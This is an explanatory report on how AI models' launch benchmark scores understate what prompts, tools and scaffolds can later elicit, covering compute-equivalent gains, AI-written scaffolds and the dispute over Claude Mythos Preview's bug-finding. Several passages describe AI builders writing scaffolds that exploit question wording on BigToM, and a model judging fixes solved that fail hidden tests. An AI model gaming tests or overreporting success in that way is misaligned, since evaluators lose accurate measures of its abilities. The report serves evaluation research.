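# When an AI Model Released at Parity Is Later Found to Have Been Ahead

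## Releasing a model at parity, and why its launch scores may mislead

Developers usually publish an AI model's test results when they release it, alongside results for competing models. Readers use these comparisons to judge which company is ahead, and some use them to check whether a company has kept to a policy of not pushing the state of the art forward. But the results depend heavily on how the developer ran the tests, and people often get better results from a model months after its release without retraining it. A model that looked level with its rivals at release can later look much stronger than it did then, but it is much harder to establish whether it is also stronger than its rivals.

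### PaLM and code-davinci-002

In 2022 Google announced the large language model PaLM and claimed that it outperformed all publicly available models on many language tasks. One competitor was code-davinci-002, a slightly earlier model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Lawrence Chan (2024) compares the two on MMLU, a test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. Variants of PaLM answered 69.6% correctly, and code-davinci-002 answered 65%. According to Chan, people in the field still came to regard code-davinci-002 as the better model for most uses.

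Chan gives two reasons. PaLM led in most subjects, but OpenAI's code-davinci-002 was substantially better at coding and mathematics, and writing software is worth more to most users than recalling facts. Code-davinci-002 also responded well to chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model answered 27 when the sample question in its prompt came with only a bare answer. When the sample answer showed its working, the same model, with no retraining, wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is right.

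Chan's claim that PaLM often does worse with chain-of-thought prompting than without it needs some correcting. Wei and colleagues at Google tried both models on ten tests of arithmetic and common sense, and PaLM improved on every one. Each model gained about 13 percentage points on average. *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023), which collects published results, most of them from step-by-step prompting, is closer to Chan's account. There code-davinci-002 leads PaLM on all five tests that have scores for both, even MMLU, and its largest lead is 47.0% to 26.2% on the programming test HumanEval.

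| Test | How the testers asked | code-davinci-002 | PaLM | Lead of code-davinci-002 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | headline figures | 65% | 69.6% | −4.6 | Chan |
| MMLU | mostly step by step | 64.5% | 62.9% | +1.6 | Fu and colleagues |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | direct answer | 19.7% | 17.9% | +1.8 | Wei and colleagues |
| GSM8K | step by step | 63.1% | 56.9% | +6.2 | Wei and colleagues |

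The two MMLU rows may be misleading. The 64.5% for code-davinci-002 is so close to Chan's 65% that the headline comparison may pair a direct-answer score for one model with a step-by-step score for the other. If so, PaLM's 4.6-point lead did not come from a like-for-like test.

The GSM8K rows are easier to compare because one team tested both models with both ways of asking. On direct questions, the models scored only 1.8 points apart. A new way of asking raised each score by about 40 points and widened the gap to 6.2 points. Most of the improvement was therefore common to both models, which had scored far below their ability on direct questions, and only a small part separated them. Someone who had followed only code-davinci-002 would have seen its score rise 43 points, and could easily have concluded that it had been far ahead all along.

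### What a launch score measures

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Some benchmarks, such as MMLU, are like exams, while others are closer to practical work. SWE-bench Verified, described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, is a set of 500 programming problems in which the model receives a body of code and a report of an issue to fix. The model has to investigate and edit the code, and automatic tests then check whether the fix works.

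A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. To do such things it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and runs it in a loop where it acts, receives the result and acts again. Scaffolds range from a calculator attached to a chatbot to systems in which one copy of the model plans the work and another checks it.

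A launch score is a benchmark result published at or within days of a model's release. It depends on the testers' set-up at the time, which includes the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples in it, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the amount of computing the model may use on each question. Announcements tend to reduce all this to one number per benchmark. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it reported an MMLU score of 88.7%. Chan points out that OpenAI had used chain-of-thought prompting for GPT-4o but compared it with scores that other models had achieved without it. Tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (86.8%) from 1.9 points to 0.4.

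Two models' scores can differ by chance, so a small gap may not mean that one model is better. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That is about 0.3 points for a score of 87% on 16,000 questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, uses 484 of the SWE-bench Verified problems, on which a score of 70% has a standard error of about 2 points. Chan regards differences of less than one point as meaningless on any benchmark, even when the standard error is smaller, because scores track real usefulness only loosely.

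Differences in set-up can change scores by far more than this. On GPQA-Diamond, an established question-and-answer test, the same model scored anywhere from 74% to 80% depending on configuration, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, an article on research by Epoch AI. Changing the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five recent models through three scaffolds on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. For one model, Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points on the harder questions when runs hit by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 when they were counted as failures. When two companies each test their own model in their own scaffold, a five-point gap between the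 results, or no gap, may reflect the scaffolds more than the models.

### The frontier, parity and elicitation

"Frontier" here means the highest capability, on a stated measure, among the AI models available at a given date. A model is released at parity if its launch scores roughly equal those of the best models already available. Common usage doesn't distinguish matching the frontier from moving past it. Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe frontier AI as AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of the day, so a "frontier model" in an announcement may have done either.

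The words "available" and "stated measure" both matter. Fu and colleagues list PaLM among the models the public could not use, so its announcement gave outside users no new ability, however strong the model was. The measure must be stated because a model can be at the frontier in coding and well behind it in general knowledge. Bengio and colleagues define a capability as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions", so a claim that a release matched the frontier is incomplete unless it also states the test conditions.

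Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model after training. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. The techniques listed in its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompts that break a task into parts, access to tools, and scaffolds. Testers can also have the model produce several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of it criticise one another's work. AISI cites research estimating that such techniques can help as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training. Even at the bottom of that range, a developer could improve a model after release as much as by training a much larger one.

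The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in one test set-up and the best score that anyone could get from it. That best score can't be observed directly, because someone may later find a better scaffold. The guidelines published by METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore aim to estimate the capability that is likely to be within reach of a plausible amount of further work. Evaluators do some basic elicitation and then look at why the model still fails. METR calls a failure "spurious" if a small fix would remove it on nearly any task. Its examples include a bug that cuts off the instructions before the model has read them, and a model that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. Evaluators should repair such failures or count the run as a success. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept,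 has no obvious fix, and it counts against the model if a genuine attempt to fix it on practice tasks has not worked. METR presents the scheme as informed guesswork and had not tested whether failures fall into these groups. It is still useful for interpreting launch scores, because a model that lost points to bugs has much more room to improve its score than one that lost the same number to bad reasoning.

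### Why a developer might promise parity

A developer that worries about the dangers of AI has reasons to avoid both leading and falling far behind. If it releases the strongest model on the market, its competitors may hurry to answer, leaving everyone less time to make the next models safe. If it falls far behind, it loses access to the systems most in need of study. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that safety research should not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that some safety problems may arise only in very capable models and some safety methods work only on large ones. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022, kept it for research, and began to deploy it once the gap to the public state of the art had narrowed. Some people took the company to have promised never to advance the frontier. The argument against falling behind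 has since become more prominent. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that the company argues in its safety policy of February 2026 that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Releasing at parity could satisfy both concerns, but only if the model really is level with the others. Customers then get about what they could already buy elsewhere, so competitors have little new to match, and the developer keeps strong models to study and some influence over the industry. If the model's launch scores understate it more than its competitors' scores understate them, the release may still set off the race that the developer wanted to avoid, some months later.

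### The question

Suppose a developer releases a model at parity, and better prompts and scaffolds later lift it well above its launch scores. Whether the release advanced the frontier depends on three easily confused things: what the model could do, whether rival models could do as much, and what the developer could have known.

What the model could do on release day depends partly on the facts and partly on what counts as an ability. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the same before and after the improvement, so in some sense the ability was there from the start. That is easier to accept when the improvement came from fixing a bug that had truncated the instructions than when it took months of engineering and a scaffold that does a good part of the job itself.

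A single model's later scores can't show whether rival models could do as much. The rivals need the same chance, and using one identical method for every model is not always fair. On a test of everyday knowledge called CSQA, Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting lowered the score of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 82.3% to 77.9% and raised that of Google's PaLM from 78.1% to 79.9%. So code-davinci-002 scores higher if both models answer directly, but PaLM scores higher if both reason in steps. If each model gets the method that suits it better, code-davinci-002 leads by 2.4 points. This report calls that last kind of comparison, with equal effort spent on each model and each tested in its own best set-up, matched elicitation. A claim about which model was ahead in reachable performance needs something like it.

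What a developer could have known at release depends on which methods existed and how thoroughly it tested. Google was well placed with PaLM because its researchers had developed chain-of-thought prompting and could try it on both models. METR proposes that evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve a model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team would later try to prove them wrong. This is a reasonable standard for diligence, but meeting it does not show which model was ahead. A model may have been well ahead of its rivals on release day even though its developer had no way to find out, and a developer that tested carelessly may still have released at parity because its competitors had tested just as carelessly.

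## How a released model's scores are raised without retraining it

Testers can raise a model's scores without changing its weights by changing what the model reads, what actions it can take, which of its answers they keep, or how much computing it uses on each question. Light fine-tuning does adjust the weights through a small amount of extra training, but it needs so little computing compared with the original training that researchers usually group it with the other methods.

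### One coding task, from a bare prompt to a full scaffold

The methods remove different causes of failure, which is easiest to see on a single task. In October 2024 Anthropic described how it ran an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, where the model scored 49% against a previous best of 45%. The account follows the model's work on one bug from start to finish. The bug report included steps for reproducing the problem, but the model never sees the tests that decide whether its repair works.

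Even an excellent programmer would probably fail if given only the bug report. The model isn't given the code, so it has to guess what the faulty file contains, and nobody puts its reply into the program.

A fuller prompt can include the relevant file and some instructions. Epoch AI, for example, tells models not to modify the project's tests. Without this instruction, a model may sensibly tidy the code, perhaps by renaming a function, and fail because the original tests still use the old name.

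Putting worked examples in the prompt can raise a model's score by showing it what kind of answer the testers want. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected many early cases of such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. In one, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters outscored the 175-billion-parameter version on a set of language tests because only the smaller model had worked examples in its prompt.

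Prompts sometimes raise a model's score only by fixing the form of its answers. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked the model Qwen3-32B which of two bands formed first. It replied "Marcy Playground was formed first", and the automatic marker, which accepted only the band's name, gave it no credit. Under this strict marking, Qwen3-32B ranked below the smaller Qwen3-8B. When Kim and colleagues accepted correct answers inside longer sentences, the order reversed.

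To get further with the bug, the model needs tools. Anthropic supplied two, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. A tool helps only if it supplies something the model lacks and the model can use it. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to call a calculator, search engine, calendar and translator, beat the much larger GPT-3 on arithmetic, facts and dates. But Davidson and colleagues note that it did not improve significantly at translation.

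The scaffold's loop lets the model use these tools one step at a time. In Anthropic's example, the model first looked through the project's files. It wrote a short script to trigger the bug, ran it, and got the reported error. After editing the source code, it ran the script again to check the repair. It submitted its work after 12 steps, and the hidden tests passed. The model could not have done this in a single reply, because it needed the result of each step to choose the next.

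Tool design also affects a model's scores. Models sometimes gave a wrong file path after moving to another folder, so Anthropic made the tool accept only complete paths. To change a file, the model quotes the text to replace, and the tool makes the change only if that text occurs exactly once. Otherwise, the tool returns an error message and the model tries again. Anthropic built on a scaffold called SWE-agent, whose designers had reasoned similarly. *SWE-agent* (2024) explains that existing software interfaces suit language models poorly, and describes a file viewer that shows a fixed number of lines at a time and lets the model jump around the file. These tools don't make the model a better programmer, but they reduce the points it loses to clerical errors.

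On longer tasks, a model can reach the limit on how much text it can take in at once, called its context window. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a window of 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and on some problems it kept trying until it had filled it. A scaffold can delay this by managing what stays in the window. *Meta-Harness* (2026) defines a harness as the code that determines what to store, retrieve and show to the model. Such code might replace old command output with a summary, or save notes to a file for later. Epoch AI's scaffold also shows the model how many tokens it has left after each turn.

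For larger jobs, a scaffold can have the model plan first. AutoGPT, a popular program from 2023, prompted GPT-4 to list sub-tasks, put them in order and store them. A scaffold can also hand sub-tasks to other copies of the model, known as sub-agents. On a coding task, one copy could search thousands of files and report back only the relevant function, so the copy making the repair has more room in its context window.

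Changing the order of a model's steps can turn a problem it consistently fails into one it usually solves. Kim and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B questions that require facts from more than one article, including one about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question in its second search and never reached the article on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. An improved scaffold instead searched for the linking name found in the first search. It reached the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

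A scaffold can also run the whole task several times and pick one of the results. It can submit the most common answer if the answers are short, or if they are programs, run them against tests or have another model rate them. DeepMind's AlphaCode generated thousands of programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests, grouped the rest by how they behaved and submitted one from each of the ten largest groups. How well this method works depends on how reliably the scaffold can identify correct results. Anthropic found that Claude often considered a task solved when its fix would fail the hidden tests, so a scaffold that relied on Claude's own judgment would pick some of those bad fixes.

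All these additions use more computing, and a larger inference budget can raise scores by itself, for instance by letting the model reason longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing spent. On that pattern, going from 100,000 tokens to 200,000 adds about as many points as going from 200,000 to 400,000. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents assigned to improve other models gained from extra tokens on easier benchmarks. But on the hardest, a set of competition mathematics problems, about 14 million more tokens produced one extra correct answer, which could be chance.

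Fine-tuning can give a model habits that a prompt doesn't reliably produce. For WebGPT, OpenAI's researchers collected about 6,200 demonstrations of people answering questions with a web browser and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this training took about 0.01% as much computing as GPT-3's original training. Outsiders can fine-tune a model only if its developer releases the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, whereas any customer can write a new prompt or scaffold.

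### Compute-equivalent gain

These methods are hard to compare by points gained, because ten points on one test may reflect a bigger improvement than ten points on another. Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to put them on a common scale in December 2023. They sorted the methods into five categories: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, "solution choice" (generating several answers and selecting among them) and "data" (producing better material for fine-tuning).

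Compute-equivalent gain puts these enhancements on a common scale. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and a model of the same family would need an estimated *C*′ of training compute to reach that score without it, the gain is *C*′/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much, on that test, as training with five times as much compute.

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running their own experiments, and some of these results showed only the minimum benefit of a technique. In one experiment, a 6-billion-parameter model generated 100 answers to each maths problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picked the best. This beat a 175-billion-parameter model that answered without a verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier method helped at least as much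 as increasing training compute by about that factor.

In other cases they used a scaling curve, which relates a model family's scores to its training compute. The simplest version assumes that multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. If *r* times more compute adds *D* points, an enhancement that adds *d* points has a gain of *r*^(*d*/*D*).

An improved verifier raised the score by about 8 points. Its predecessor had learned from whether the final answers to practice problems were right, so it sometimes learned to approve faulty reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. The new one learned from people's checks of every step of the reasoning. With the old kind of verifier, a model trained with about 200 times more compute had scored 72%, against 52% for the smaller model, a difference of 20 points. The 8-point gain was therefore equivalent to using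 about 200^(8/20), or roughly 8, times more training compute.

| Category | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer (1 = no change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer | over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | chain of thought | about 9 or more on some tests | none | about 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores several lines of action | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 |
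| Solution choice | verifier picks from 100 answers | over 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | about 200 |
| Data | fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on two tests; over 67 on two harder ones | about 10% | 1 |

Epoch AI, which took part in the research, summarizes the survey's findings as gains of 5 to 20 times, the same range AISI cites, for under 1% of the cost of training. This excludes the cost of running the enhanced model, which can be large, as the last column shows. But someone who only wants to demonstrate an ability needs to run the model only a few times, so many people besides the developer can afford to improve a released model.

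The individual figures are uncertain because the scaling-curve formula is sensitive to small changes in the curve. If 200 times more compute had added 10 points instead of 20, the same 8-point improvement would have counted as a 70-fold gain in compute, approximately. For one combination of fine-tuning and voting on a maths test, the formula gives a gain of 1.2 million times. Davidson and colleagues find some of their own estimates implausibly high and suspect that the simple curve does not describe how scores rise. A huge gain may mean only that extra training helps little on that test.

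Davidson and colleagues based their estimate for chain-of-thought prompting on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. That model scored lower than it should have for the compute used to train it, which made the prompting look more valuable. When they repeated the estimate with another set of models, they got gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests and no meaningful figure on the eighth. These tests also involved less mathematics than the original ones, so the training problem may explain only part of the difference. Selection may also bias the estimate, since researchers who invent a method tend to report the tests on which it does well.

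The measure works worst for agents. A language model without a scaffold cannot run a program, however much compute was used to train it, so for many scaffolds *C*′ does not exist and Davidson and colleagues gave no figure.

A compute-equivalent gain also does not show whether a model was ahead of its rivals. In the LATS example in the table, GPT-3.5 in the scaffold outscored GPT-4 with basic prompting, but GPT-4 could have used the scaffold too.

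### What has changed since 2023

The survey describes models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, so its numbers shouldn't be applied to current ones. Some of the methods are now part of training. In 2022 users had to prompt a model to reason step by step, but developers now train models to do it, mainly with reinforcement learning that rewards correct outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this training often leads models to write longer responses, and that the extra length is associated with better results.

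Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gains as reasoning. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then estimated how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA-Diamond, it would have needed about nine times as much, although the extra training for o1 probably added less than 20%. For Anthropic's models, the estimated multiples ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Reasoning training and longer reasoning at the time of use contributed roughly equally. These estimates are uncertain, partly because Epoch AI had to guess which earlier model each reasoning model came from.

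Launch scores therefore now tend to include a gain that testers of older models had to add themselves. But testers can often still set how long the model reasons. In Epoch AI's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times more tokens with its extended-thinking mode on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, points out that improvements after training can be much larger with reasoning models because testers can keep raising the inference budget.

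Developers may train models to do some of what scaffolds now do, as they have with prompts. In an August 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain expected developers to train agents to work together instead of relying on elaborate prompts. AI systems have also begun to write scaffolds.

### Scaffolds written by AI systems

*Meta-Harness* describes a coding agent that reads the code, scores and logs of earlier scaffolds, then writes new ones without changing the model inside them. One scaffold found this way raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level maths problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models that the search had not used. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the model's failures are sorted into recurring patterns, and the model itself, rather than a separate agent, then proposes small edits to its scaffold.

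The gains from improving a scaffold vary a lot. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) had five leading models try to improve scaffolds for other models, and scored the results on test cases that the improvers could not see. Each score is the share of the possible improvement achieved, where 0 means no change and 1 means a perfect result. Claude Opus 5 did best on all three tasks that began with a working scaffold, scoring 0.63 on OfficeQA, 0.48 on BrowseComp-Plus and 0.29 on Terminal-Bench, where the agent works in a command-line terminal. GPT-5.6 Terra achieved almost no improvement on the last two. The starting scaffolds were deliberately crude, so a developer that had already tuned its own scaffold should expect smaller gains.

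In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied scaffolds that a strong model, the builder, writes for a weaker one, the target. They used four benchmarks of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. The builder saw 5% of the questions with their answers. It could write prompts, rules or ordinary code, test its scaffold on those questions and revise it. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions, without letting the builder see the full set. They did this 72 times, with various builders and two targets.

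Called directly with a simple prompt, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% across the benchmarks. All 57 scaffolds built for it raised that score, to 76% on average and 91% at best. The full-sized GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a scaffold, so a scaffold can lift a smaller model well above a larger one. A scaffold that people had designed for such questions scored 94%, slightly better than the best automatic one. Builders that reasoned for longer wrote better scaffolds. Those written by Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 71% at its lowest reasoning setting and 86% at its highest.

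Five builders wrote scaffolds for both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started 27 points ahead at 76%. The weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, gained 26 points on average and Gemini gained 11, which narrowed the gap to 12 points. Qian and colleagues attribute the difference in gains to Gemini having fewer errors left to correct. Gemini's average score fell slightly on two of the benchmarks, apparently because the added rules made it miss questions it would otherwise have got right.

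Almost all of Gemini's gain came from one benchmark, BigToM. Each question has two possible answers, and the correct one depends on whether a character saw something change. Both targets scored about 50% without help, no better than guessing. The builders noticed that the wording often reveals whether the character saw the change, and wrote code that used this to choose the answer. On average, code or fixed rules answered about 94% of the questions. The best scaffolds scored 100%, but that is poor evidence that the target had become better at understanding people.

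Qian and colleagues do not regard this as cheating, because finding such patterns is part of the builder's skill. That is fair if the aim is to measure the builder, but a claim about the target depends on whether the scaffold would still help on questions with a different structure. Kim and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by having Claude Opus 5 improve a scaffold for the open model GPT-OSS-20B on three sets of classification questions, then moving it to three new sets. On all three new sets, the model solved fewer questions within 64 attempts than it did with the plain scaffold. One rule in the improved scaffold allowed several answers to a question, which suited legal cases with more than one criminal charge but caused errors on a set of banking queries that each needed exactly one answer.

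Qian and colleagues conclude that on the other three benchmarks, the scaffolds did make the reasoning easier for the target model. For questions about what one character thinks another believes, for example, a scaffold can keep track of who saw what and give the model a simpler question. Even with the best scaffolds, accuracy fell from nearly 100% on questions with no nested beliefs to 70% on those with four levels. GPT-5.4-mini also gained about 19 points from scaffolds it wrote itself, so some of the improvement did not depend on a stronger model.

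But the scaffolds often answered questions without using the target model. Even on these three benchmarks, code or fixed rules answered about 36% to 51% of the questions on average. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a scaffold that scored 88% across the four benchmarks, but its code and rules, rather than GPT-5.4-mini, answered practically every question.

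## Which capability counts as the model's own

When a scaffold's code answers nearly every question, the score has little to do with the model. But testers can't discount scaffolds altogether, because models need them for many tasks. How much of an improved score should be credited to the model depends on what "capability" means, and people use the word for four different things.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, shows how much the four can differ. The player sees a coloured grid, gets no instructions, and has to work out the controls, the rules and the aim by experimenting. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many moves this takes compared with people new to the game.

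In the narrowest sense, a model's own capability is its launch score, which records what one team got from the model with one set-up. In the benchmark's official set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

"Capability" can also mean the best score known at a given date. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this was at least 38.3% by 29 July 2026, because OpenAI had changed two settings that control what the model retains. The best known score can only rise, and it depends on how hard people have tried to raise it, so it can differ between two equally able models if people experiment more with the popular one.

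Reachable capability is the best performance people could get from a model with a stated budget and stated outside help, even if no one has done so yet. Testers have to estimate it, as METR tries to do by asking which failures a small fix would remove.

Finally, "capability" can cover everything the model could ever output. A language model picks each token at random, and every token has at least a tiny chance of being picked. The model could therefore, in principle, produce a sequence of button presses that wins any ARC-AGI-3 game, but so could any other model or a program that presses buttons at random. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, gives the chance that random play wins the first level of one game as exactly 1 in 355. If this counted as capability, all models would be equally capable and no release could advance the frontier.

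### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt. It fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.05, 50 attempts give a 92% chance. With *p* = 0.001, a tester who makes a handful of attempts will almost certainly see only failures, but 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance. The random button-presser needs about 1,060 tries for a 95% chance of success on that first level.

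A benchmark score doesn't show *p* for each problem. A model that scores 5% may have a 5% chance on every problem, in which case 50 attempts at each would solve most of them. Or it may always solve the same 5% of problems and never solve the rest, in which case further attempts add nothing.

Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can tell which ones succeeded. Fifty attempts at *p* = 0.05 produce two or three right answers on average and about 47 wrong ones. Picking one at random is no better than making a single attempt. In a game, the software shows when the player has won, and in programming, tests reject much of the bad code. For many other tasks, the only checkers are unreliable. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones. It would accept about seven of the 50 answers, and about a third of those would be right. It would accept about 300 answers from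 3,000 attempts at *p* = 0.001, and only three would be right.

So we can't say whether a model can solve a problem without stating a budget. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 1% with ten attempts and 95% with 3,000, but making 3,000 attempts is useful only if a very good checker can identify a correct answer among them. The budget therefore has to include the resources used for checking, which may be mostly people's time.

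### Eliciting a capability or creating one

Even with a stated budget, it may be unclear whether help brought out something the model could already do or supplied something it couldn't. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a test based on a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget. Help that makes some of these behaviours more likely is elicitation, and help that adds to the set is creation. The paper is about post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its initial training on large amounts of text, but the same test can be applied to prompts and scaffolds.

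A large rise in a score can come entirely from elicitation. Many training methods reward good answers while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer *y* is proportional to *p*₀(*y*) × e^(*R*(*y*)/*β*), where *p*₀ is its probability before training, *R* is its reward, and *β* sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, and training rewards right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0. If *β* = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^10, or about 22,000, and the model then answers correctly 96% of the time. If *β* = 0.2, the figure is only 13%, so a modest change in training can produce a sudden jump in scores. In both cases, anyone with 3,000 attempts and a good checker could have obtained the right answer from the model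 before training.

By the same formula, no reward in this kind of training can raise *p*₀ if it is zero. In practice the more important case is behaviour that Li and Liu describe as lying behind a barrier, because the model has to get through a series of unlikely steps to reach it. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, it completes the task once in 10 billion attempts. A scaffold that checks each step and saves progress would need about ten attempts per step, or 100 in all. Li and Liu place such gains nearer to creation, because the scaffold has changed how the model arrives at its answers.

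The criterion gives different results for different kinds of help:

- **A hint.** If the model finds the key step once in 50 attempts without the hint, and a checker can recognise it, the hint only saves attempts. If thousands of attempts never produce the step, the person who wrote the hint supplied it.
- **A tool.** Li and Liu list tools among the things that can extend a model's reach, so by their criterion a calculator can create the ability to multiply long numbers. That ability belongs to the model and the calculator together. The model's own part is working out what to calculate.
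- **A fine-tune.** The result depends on the training examples. Training a model on its own correct answers mainly makes them more frequent, whereas training it on a stronger model's solutions can teach it methods that it would never have found. Both may produce the same score.
- **A scaffold that contains the solution method.** This may show nothing about the model. The ARC Prize Foundation has published a program that scores 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying moves that people made. Swapping in a much weaker model is a simple way to detect such a scaffold, because the score will hardly fall.

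Li and Liu offer no experiments and no standard way to measure accessible support, which they accept depends on the budget and the method of producing answers. The starting set-up can therefore decide whether a capability counts as created. Qwen3-8B could answer Kim and colleagues' question about *Blow Out* only with the improved scaffold, which looks like creation. But most people would say that the model could answer the question all along and that its first scaffold was bad, because the improved one contained no facts about the film and only changed what the model searched for.

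### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The flaws it had found included one in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler, 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

Within two days AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws, argued that much of this did not require an exceptional model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes showing eight small or cheap models the flawed code from each system. The models had no tools, but the prompts explained some of the context and sometimes hinted at what to consider. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, a second came close, and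 another declared the code secure.

A reader then found that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after programmers fixed it. Fort ran six models three times each on the repaired code. Only one model correctly classified it as safe every time, and three classified it as vulnerable every time. A model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored perfectly on the original FreeBSD test, so that test alone is weak evidence of skill.

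Critics also objected that AISLE had done most of the work by isolating the code. Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, tried to test models under conditions closer to Anthropic's. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) asked five models to find the flaw in a whole file, and then in just the relevant function (a short, self-contained piece of a program), running each test eight times per model.

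| | AISLE: isolated code, with context and some hints | Semgrep: whole file | Semgrep: relevant function only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD flaw | all 8 models recognised it | no full explanation; GPT-5.4 explained part of it in 2 of 8 runs | no full explanation; Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of it in all 8 runs |
| OpenBSD flaw | 1 of 8 models explained it fully | no full explanation; Qwen 3.6-plus explained most of it in 1 of 8 runs | Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-plus each explained it fully in 1 of 8 runs |

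Semgrep's conclusion that the models cannot find these flaws without "extremely revealing hints" is a little too strong, because two models came close to finding the FreeBSD flaw once they were told which function to read. Semgrep's results still support the critics' point that narrowing the search was a large part of the task.

Eight runs are also too few to show what a model could find on a larger budget. Anthropic said it ran its scaffold on OpenBSD about 1,000 times, for under $20,000 in total. A model with a 0.3% chance of finding the flaw per run would have a 95% chance of finding it in 1,000 runs, but only a 2% chance in eight. Neither company tested Mythos Preview alongside the other models, so their results don't measure its lead.

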